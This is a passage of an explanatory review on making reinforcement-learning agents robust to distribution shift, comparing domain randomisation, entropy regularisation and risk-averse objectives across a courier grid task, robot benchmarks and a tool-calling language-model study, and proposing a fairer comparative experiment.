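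Roboticists have automated a version of this rule for training data. *Shaping Laser Pulses with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that ranges set by hand can be wide enough to reduce performance. It uses DORAEMON, a method that looks for the most varied training distribution on which the agent still succeeds at a minimum rate. A courier firm could similarly increase the variety of its demand maps until the courier's gain over the greedy rule fell below a chosen level.

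Curtis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-based Domain Randomization for Learning and Sequencing Robotic Skills*, train a neural network to generate the training conditions. They reward it for conditions in which the agent does well and for keeping those conditions varied. Across six simulated robot tasks and one real one, this produced more robust agents than methods that learn simpler distributions. But both approaches base the amount of variety on what the agent can handle, which may not prepare it for the next change in demand.

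A simpler option is to invent several plausible maps, tune the remedy on some and test it on the rest. Enders and colleagues could have chosen β, α and the share of redrawn parcels using five of their shifted maps and reported results on the other six, which would have given a fairer estimate of what a firm can expect. But a firm that can invent maps for tuning could also train on them, which would make the wider applicability of risk aversion matter less.

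Data manipulation has a practical advantage here because it needs less precise tuning. Any share between 40% and 100% gave good results under shift, whereas a poor choice of α or β could lose most of the benefit. This advantage may not hold elsewhere. In robot simulations, *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026) found that narrow randomisation often helped, that broader randomisation could undo the gain, and that the best breadth depended on the task and the algorithm.

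Sometimes it is best to add no extra caution. *Distributionally Robust Deep Q-Learning* (2025) trained trading agents on simulated prices and tested them on the real S&P 500 share index. The real market was more rewarding than the simulated one, so agents trained on the simulator invested too little, and robust training made them invest even less. The robust agents' returns were similar to the ordinary agent's or slightly lower, though nearly all of them did better on measures that account for risk. A courier trained to be cautious in a poor year could likewise miss profits when demand improves.

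### One courier on a small grid

No one appears to have published a replication of the delivery experiment or a later comparison of all three remedies on an operations problem. The closest work is by Udovichenko and colleagues, who ran the published code with three alternative critic losses and measured returns on demand that differed from the training demand. The Itakura–Saito loss did about as well as one alternative, but the loss based on exponentiated values made training unstable.

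Udovichenko and colleagues tested critics rather than the original findings. They replaced the single-sample critic but did not compare their agents to ones trained with a permanent entropy bonus or on redrawn parcels. They also used β = −0.1, a twentieth of the best value in the original experiment, and trained for 500,000 steps, a quarter of the original length. If they left the entropy schedule unchanged, training ended before the exploration bonus was due to switch off.

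A task with one courier on 25 cells is far simpler than the problems it represents. Granados and Pacheco complain that existing model-free methods for risk-averse learning are limited to simple tasks, and this is such a task. In his dissertation, Enders develops a separate algorithm that dispatches fleets of up to 250 vehicles on real taxi data, but he leaves making it risk-sensitive and testing it under shifted demand to future work. With many vehicles, a change in demand could also affect how well they coordinate, which an experiment with one courier can't measure.

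The experiment also covers only one kind of change. The test uses a different map of demand from training and keeps it fixed throughout, while the streets, rewards and time limit stay the same. Enders suggests trying changes to the time limit and rewards next. *Two-Timescale Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Resilient Operations* (2026) uses a broader test for a business that stocks several classes of vehicle. Its four settings are no shocks, supply shocks only, demand shocks only, and both together. A demand shock changes the number of customers and the classes they want, while a supply shock cuts the number of vehicles delivered and may delay them. The agent can't see a shock coming and has to infer it from sales and deliveries.

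Different changes in demand can favour different methods. *Distributionally Robust Dynamic Inventory Control* (2026) compares a robust ordering policy that uses recent demand to predict future demand with an ordinary policy that treats each period's demand as independent. When the pattern of demand stayed the same, the robust policy had lower average costs (872.9 against 908.6). When recent demand no longer helped predict future demand, the ordinary policy had lower costs (848.9 against 869.8). The robust policy was designed for uncertainty about how much demand would vary, but it still relied on recent demand being informative. The courier experiment does not test this, because it changes where parcels appear but never makes one parcel's location depend on the previous one's.

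## Do the gains carry over to changes nobody planned for?

Redrawing parcels produced the most robust couriers in the delivery experiment, but it varied the same thing that later changed. If streets had closed instead, a courier trained on more even demand might have coped no better than an ordinary one. Data manipulation always requires guessing what will change, whereas entropy regularisation and risk aversion are supposed to work without that guess.

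Queeney and Benosman (2023) make this case for risk aversion in *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They object that domain randomisation requires detailed access to a simulator and enough knowledge of the task to choose a training distribution. Their method, RAMU ("risk-averse model uncertainty"), needs only ordinary data from a single training environment.

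The benefit of randomising the training environments can depend on guessing correctly what will change. In *Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees* (2023), agents that trained on half of the test environments earned 1.14 times the reward of an ordinary agent with the same safety limits. Randomisation helped little when training varied a different parameter from the one that changed in the test.

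Entropy regularisation and risk aversion still depend on guesses, although much vaguer ones than "friction will fall". Entropy regularisation relies on the agent having practised an alternative that still works after the change, and risk aversion relies on the bad outcomes having already occurred in training. Any of the three remedies could leave an agent unprepared, so it matters how much each one still protects against changes it is not suited to.

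### Wider practice on 18 control tasks

*Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints*, a July 2026 study by Hany Hamed and three colleagues, compares PPO, SAC and TD-MPC2, an algorithm that learns a model of its environment and plans with it. The 18 simulated tasks include walking, balancing a pole and spinning an object with a finger. Each agent trained either with fixed physics or with physics randomised over one of four ranges. To randomise the physics, the program multiplied mass, damping, motor strength, friction and the length of the robot's links by random factors, three of which are shown here.

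| Breadth | Mass | Friction | Link length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.85–1.15 | 0.70–1.30 | 0.95–1.05 |
| Moderate | 0.80–1.20 | 0.60–1.40 | 0.90–1.10 |
| Broad | 0.70–1.30 | 0.50–1.50 | 0.85–1.15 |
| Extensive | 0.50–1.80 | 0.30–2.00 | 0.80–1.20 |
| Shifted test | 0.70–0.85 or 1.15–1.30 | 0.50–0.70 or 1.30–1.50 | 0.85–0.95 or 1.05–1.15 |

Agents with broad or extensive training did not consistently outperform those with narrow training on the shifted test, even though every test condition fell within the broader training ranges and was new to the narrowly trained agents. On the finger-spinning task, for example, narrow randomisation worked well for all three algorithms.

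Hamed and colleagues suggest that wider randomisation makes the task harder to learn and leaves less practice in any one region. If the program draws the five factors independently, about one training environment in 32 has all five within the shifted test's ranges under broad randomisation, and about one in 520 does under extensive randomisation. An agent doesn't need to practise an exact combination to cope with it, but "covering" the test conditions is clearly a weaker guarantee than it sounds.

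SAC had no consistent advantage over the other two algorithms. This counts slightly against entropy regularisation, but the evidence is indirect because the study never varied the entropy coefficient on its own. SAC also differs from PPO in how it reuses old experience, and PPO trained in 2,048 simulators at once while SAC used one. These differences could have hidden a benefit from the entropy bonus.

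The researchers trained with six random seeds and tested only the best run, which adds to the uncertainty. If runs vary according to a normal distribution, the best of six is on average 1.27 standard deviations above the mean, so this choice most inflates the results of the algorithm whose runs vary most. The published spread is across 15 test environments and doesn't include variation between training runs.

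Randomisation substantially improved SAC on two tasks, walking and standing. SAC had its usual entropy bonus both with and without randomisation, so the bonus at that setting had left substantial room for improvement.

### Language models whose tools fail

Researchers have also applied domain randomisation to language models that call tools, which are outside programs such as a calendar or a flight search. The model reads a request, picks a tool from a list and writes the tool's name and arguments. In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models on 199 such tasks and on 22 kinds of problem taken from bug reports and earlier research.

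There are four kinds of trouble. The request or the tool descriptions may contain typos or unusual wording. The tool list may include distracting tools, most with the same name as the right one. Names and descriptions may mislead the model about which tool is cheaper or faster. Finally, the first call may fail with a runtime error, such as a timeout or a rejected password, and the model has to try again.

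Zhou and colleagues then trained a model with 3 billion parameters by reinforcement learning. They followed an existing recipe but replaced its roughly 4,000 examples with altered ones from the first three groups. They left out runtime errors so that any improvement there would have to come from training on the other alterations. The table shows the loss of accuracy in percentage points, relative to the same model's accuracy on unaltered tasks.

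| Kind of trouble | In the altered training data? | Before training | After ordinary training | After altered training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos and rewordings | Yes | 1.4 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| Distracting tools | Yes | 19.5 | 14.3 | 14.7 |
| Misleading cost or speed | Yes | 44.6 | 45.0 | 33.1 |
| Runtime errors | No | 23.7 | 31.5 | 23.1 |

Altered training reduced the accuracy lost to runtime errors by 8.4 points compared with ordinary training, although it included no such errors. Accuracy on unaltered tasks stayed about the same, at 64.3% against 63.8%.

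The researchers think the difficult examples made the model more persistent. After ordinary training, the model failed 808 of 1,194 trials with runtime errors. In 380 of these it gave up, often suggesting that the user try again later. After altered training, it failed 702 trials and gave up in about 240 of these. It also made slightly more wrong calls than after ordinary training (about 462 against 428), which would fit a model that kept trying without always knowing what to do.

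The gain from altered training looks less impressive when compared with the model before training. Ordinary training increased the accuracy lost to runtime errors by nearly eight points, while altered training left it about the same. Perhaps clean examples, in which the first call always works, taught the model to give up when a call fails, and altered examples only prevented this. Accuracy under runtime errors was 37.1% before training, 32.3% after ordinary training and 41.2% after altered training. Altered training therefore improved on the starting model by about four points, but it raised accuracy on unaltered tasks by nearly as much.

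Distracting tools are the opposite case. The altered data included them, but the loss they caused did not fall, so anticipating a change is not always enough. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the small model's limited capacity. Their results for larger models fit that explanation. In all three model families that they tested at several sizes, from 8 to 32 billion parameters, the largest model lost less from distracting tools than the smallest. In one family, the loss fell from 15.6 points to 9.0 and then to roughly zero as model size increased.

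In a further experiment, Zhou and colleagues trained the model only on typos, rewordings and distracting tools, then tested it on misleading information about cost and speed. Its accuracy was 23.0%, compared with 18.8% after ordinary training. When a training set of the same size also included misleading information, accuracy reached 30.3%. Training on the other changes alone therefore achieved 4.2 points of this 11.5-point gain, or a little over a third.

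That fraction comes from one small model on short tasks, and the published error margins account for the choice of test questions but not for random variation between training runs. A second model, trained on half altered and half clean examples, lost almost the same amount to runtime errors (23.2 points), which makes it less likely that the first result was due to chance in training. The study varied only the training data, so it does not show how altering data compares with entropy bonuses or risk-averse objectives.

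### From five algorithms to twenty

Tests of robust reinforcement learning used to be hard to compare because each research group chose its own tasks and disturbances. Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024) offered an early common benchmark in *RRLS*. They compared five algorithms on five simulated robots whose friction and body masses could change, with ten random seeds for each. They scaled the scores so that TD3, a standard algorithm without an entropy bonus, gets 0, and M2TD3, which trains against an adversary that chooses the physics, gets 1.

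| Algorithm | Average over all test physics | Worst test physics |
|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 0 | 0 |
| Domain randomisation | 1.68 | 0.52 |
| M2TD3 | 1 | 1 |
| RARL (an adversary pushes the robot) | −0.30 | 0.33 |
| NR-MDP (an adversary interferes with actions) | −0.58 | −0.58 |

Domain randomisation did best on average and M2TD3 did best in the worst case, as expected from their objectives, though the worst-case scores vary a lot between seeds. The comparison provides little evidence about unplanned changes, because the researchers trained both methods on the same ranges of physics settings that they used for testing.

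It also leaves out two of the three approaches. Zouitine and colleagues mention that SAC's entropy bonus and risk-averse objectives can make agents more robust, but they class both as methods that learn from a single environment, and they test no such methods. They expect these methods to perform worse because the agent never sees data from the rest of the uncertainty set.

*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) presents a much larger benchmark. Its main comparison covers 20 algorithms, 14 designed for robustness and 6 standard. Half of the 220 test settings are for agents that learn by interacting with a simulator, and half are for agents that learn from recorded data. The tasks involve locomotion, manipulation, navigation and driving. After training, the researchers froze each policy and tested it with altered physics or, in a few settings, with interference in its actions.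 They used five training seeds and 20 episodes per setting.

The changes fell into four levels of severity. For the simulated walking robots, for example, gravity was off by 10% at the mildest level and by 40% at the most severe. On a scale where 0 is roughly a random policy and 100 an expert one, the robust algorithms led the standard ones by 10.3 points at the mildest level and by 5.1 at the most severe. Scores in both groups fell as the changes grew. Robust training therefore still helped under the most severe changes, but only about half as much as under the mildest.

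The lead also comes partly from the algorithms the robust methods build on. Three methods that train on imagined futures from a learned model beat the standard group by 9.8 points on average, but beat the algorithm they extend by only 2.5, which is within the margin of error. Methods that alter the training environment beat their own starting algorithms by 6.6 points, with a 95% interval from 3.8 to 9.6. This is the benchmark's fairest figure for data manipulation, although it averages just two methods, and the family includes adversarial training as well as domain randomisation.

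On the walking robots, the version of SAC with domain randomisation trained with factors between 0.9 and 1.1. The mildest tests were at the edge of that range and the others were outside it. Training therefore covered the kind of change but not the larger sizes, which is probably common in practice.

### Changes of the wrong kind

Chen and colleagues tested another 44 settings, nearly all on a hopping robot, to see whether a method helps mainly with the changes it was designed for. These settings altered the physics, observations, actions or timing, or disturbed the rewards during training. The methods did not reliably do best on the changes they were designed for.

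SAC with domain randomisation, which is meant to handle altered physics, ranked first in that test and also when the robot's actions were delayed. ATLA-SA, which trains against an adversary that disturbs the agent's observations, ranked first under disturbed observations and also under disturbed actions. These results suggest that training on one kind of change can help with another, much as altered examples helped the tool-calling model with runtime errors.

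These leads may not come from the practice alone. ATLA-SA trained for about 5 million steps, while ordinary PPO had 2 million and SAC 1 million. It also has a memory of its last 100 steps, which may let it identify what has changed during an episode. Chen and colleagues trained ATLA-SA for longer to match its official configuration, which is reasonable for judging published algorithms but makes it harder to tell why one does better.

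Even the strongest methods lost more than half of their normal scores when several conditions changed at once. Chen and colleagues tested ATLA-SA and RORL, their best algorithm for recorded data, on the hopping robot and on a robot arm that pushes an object. The hopping robot faced altered friction, body mass and motor strength, along with pushes, noise in its joints and delayed actions. Delay alone cut the score by about two-thirds, because a robot that corrects its balance too late falls over.

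Failure on the pushing task is not surprising, because the mass of the arm's parts ranged from 3% to 32 times the normal value and the damping of its joints varied even more. The hopping result is more worrying, because the ranges for friction, mass and motor strength were fairly moderate and came from the training of a real humanoid robot.

In this benchmark, Chen and colleagues count SAC, which adjusts its entropy bonus automatically, as a standard algorithm, and they set the entropy coefficient of ordinary PPO to zero in the main comparison. SAC and similar algorithms did better on the walking robots, while PPO and its relatives did better in a maze and on a racing track. The researchers attribute this pattern to how the algorithms use past experience. Any protection from SAC's entropy bonus would raise the standard group's score and make robust methods look less useful, but the benchmark's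 design doesn't separate that effect from the others.

### RAMU on two robots

Risk aversion appears in the benchmark through RAMU, which does not penalise ordinary bad luck. It starts from a distribution over possible dynamics p and uses the Bellman equation

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × ρ over p of ( E[ Q(s′, a′) ] ),

where the average is over next states drawn from p and actions from the policy, and the risk measure ρ compares the results for different p. The agent is thus neutral about chance and cautious about its ignorance of the dynamics. Like the risk measures in earlier sections, this one has an imaginary adversary. Queeney and Benosman prove that it changes how likely each p is, separately for every state and action.

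In the version that Chen and colleagues tested, the program alters each next state slightly in five ways and ranks the five values that result. It then weights them using a formula called the Wang transform. At their setting, the weights are about 46%, 23%, 15%, 10% and 6%, from the lowest value to the highest. If the values are 2, 7, 8, 9 and 10, their ordinary average is 7.2, but the cautious, weighted average is 5.2.

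This avoids the main weakness of the risk-sensitive courier's critic, which used only one next state at a time. It can also prepare the agent for states that never occurred in training, provided the critic estimates their values sensibly. But the designer must still choose how much to alter the next states. Shifting a robot's position slightly may imitate the effect of unexpected friction well, but no small shift in the courier's position resembles the effect of a closed street.

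Chen and colleagues left RAMU out of the main comparison and tested it on two more demanding simulations, a walking humanoid and an arm that opens a drawer. They compared it with PPO, PPO with domain randomisation, ATLA, and SPiDR, which trains on varied physics and penalises actions whose consequences are uncertain. They used three seeds per method and measured performance and safety. Safety meant that the humanoid stayed upright for 20 seconds despite delayed actions and that the arm rarely pushed its joints to their limits.

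Only RAMU and SPiDR kept both measures high on both robots, and SPiDR was more consistent. On the drawer task, PPO with domain randomisation succeeded as often as SPiDR (99.6% of the time), but none of its episodes stayed within the safety limit, compared with 84% of SPiDR's.

RAMU's result on the arm may be due to its safety limit rather than its risk aversion. RAMU did have the disadvantage of training in an unvaried simulator, while ATLA, SPiDR and the randomised PPO agent all had varied training. But only RAMU and SPiDR had a safety limit in their training objective, and nothing in the other methods' objectives rewarded protecting the arm's joints. A fair test of the risk measure would add an agent with the same safety limit and an ordinary average in place of ρ. The humanoid result is somewhat better evidence for risk aversion, because RAMU did not train with delayed actions, while the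 other three trained with delays of 20 to 60 milliseconds, close to the 20 to 80 milliseconds in the test. But there too the safety limit may have encouraged gentler movements.

### An experiment that would separate the remedies

None of these studies compares data manipulation, entropy regularisation and risk aversion with equal tuning effort. Hamed and colleagues varied the breadth of randomisation but not the entropy bonus, and Zhou and colleagues varied only the data. Chen and colleagues included some form of all three, but with different base algorithms, different amounts of training and, for RAMU, a different set of tasks. The courier experiment compared all three, but only when demand moved.

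The courier's grid would still suit a better test, because it takes little compute to simulate and all three remedies can be applied to it. The researchers could prepare three kinds of change: demand moves to other blocks, streets close, or parcels expire sooner. They would then train three versions of data manipulation, each varying only one of these.

| Agent | Demand moves | Streets close | Parcels expire sooner |
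|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on redrawn parcels | planned | unplanned | unplanned |
| Trained on random closures | unplanned | planned | unplanned |
| Trained on random time limits | unplanned | unplanned | planned |
| Permanent entropy bonus | unplanned | unplanned | unplanned |
| Risk-averse objective | unplanned | unplanned | unplanned |

In the first three rows, the gap between the planned and unplanned cells would measure how much it helps to guess the change correctly. Comparing the unplanned cells with the last two rows would then address the main dispute. A plain SAC agent would provide the baseline, and every agent should use the same network, number of training steps and early exploration bonus. The risk-averse agent's critic should average over several next states, or it would again be unclear which risk the agent is avoiding.

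Each remedy would get the same number of trial runs, say 20, to find its best strength. For each change, the researchers would choose the strength using only the unchanged town and the other two changes, so that no remedy is tuned to the change it is tested on. The strength used for the closed-streets test, for example, would be one that worked well in the unchanged town, when demand moved, and when parcels expired sooner. Data manipulation would still take somewhat more effort, because someone must also decide what to vary. One group could make that decision before another group designs the tests.

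The three changes should be about equally harmful, but their physical size is a poor guide to how much harm they do. Chen and colleagues found that blurring a robot's camera images cut its performance to a third, while a change in brightness that altered the images seven times as much barely affected performance. The researchers could instead adjust each change until plain SAC loses half of its advantage over the greedy rule. They should use separate training runs for this, so that an unlucky plain agent doesn't distort the comparison. They should also check that an agent trained in the changed town can still do well there, since no remedy can help if every route is closed.

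The result also depends on whether the courier can see closed streets. If it can't, and a blocked move leaves it where it is, a courier that always takes its preferred action could stay stuck until something else on the grid changes. Even a little randomness would free it, so the entropy bonus would appear to help a lot. Running the test with both visible and invisible closures would show how much of the benefit came from getting unstuck in this way.

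Three seeds would be too few. Suppose scores vary between training runs with a standard deviation of 10 points. The researchers would then need about 16 runs of each remedy to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 10 points between two remedies, and about 63 runs of each to detect a difference of 5 points. They should report every run, and give the worst result across the three changes as well as the average. With 16 runs per setting, the whole experiment would take a few hundred training runs, which is feasible for a task this small.

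Combinations of methods are also worth considering, especially risk aversion with varied training data, but their benefits may not add up. *On Surprising Effects of Risk-Aware Domain Randomization for Contact-Rich Sampling-based Predictive Control* (2026) describes a robot that pushes a T-shaped block to a target. Before acting, its controller simulates many possible plans under several versions of the physics. It can judge each plan by its average, worst or best result across those versions. When the controller's model of the physics was wrong, the optimistic rule worked best over 20 simulated runs.

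The proposed explanation is that optimism keeps plans in the search that could be improved, although it can also hide where the best plan lies. Suppose one plan has a penalty of 2 under one version of the physics and 9 under two others, while a second plan has a penalty of 6 under all three. The pessimistic rule prefers the second plan. The first might barely touch the block, and only in one version, but the search could improve it into a good push. This controller makes new plans instead of training a policy, so the finding may not apply to the courier. It is still a reason to test a risk-seeking setting alongside the cautious ones.

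Having to guess what will change would be a weak objection to data manipulation if courier agents that practised on the wrong changes did as well as those trained with an entropy bonus or a risk-averse objective. But if they did no better than plain SAC while the other agents kept their gains, a firm with no idea what might change would have good reason to prefer an entropy bonus or risk aversion. The tool-calling results suggest something in between, since practice on the wrong changes gave roughly a third of the gain from practice on the right ones. Nobody has yet measured whether an entropy bonus or risk aversion would do better than practice on the wrong changes.
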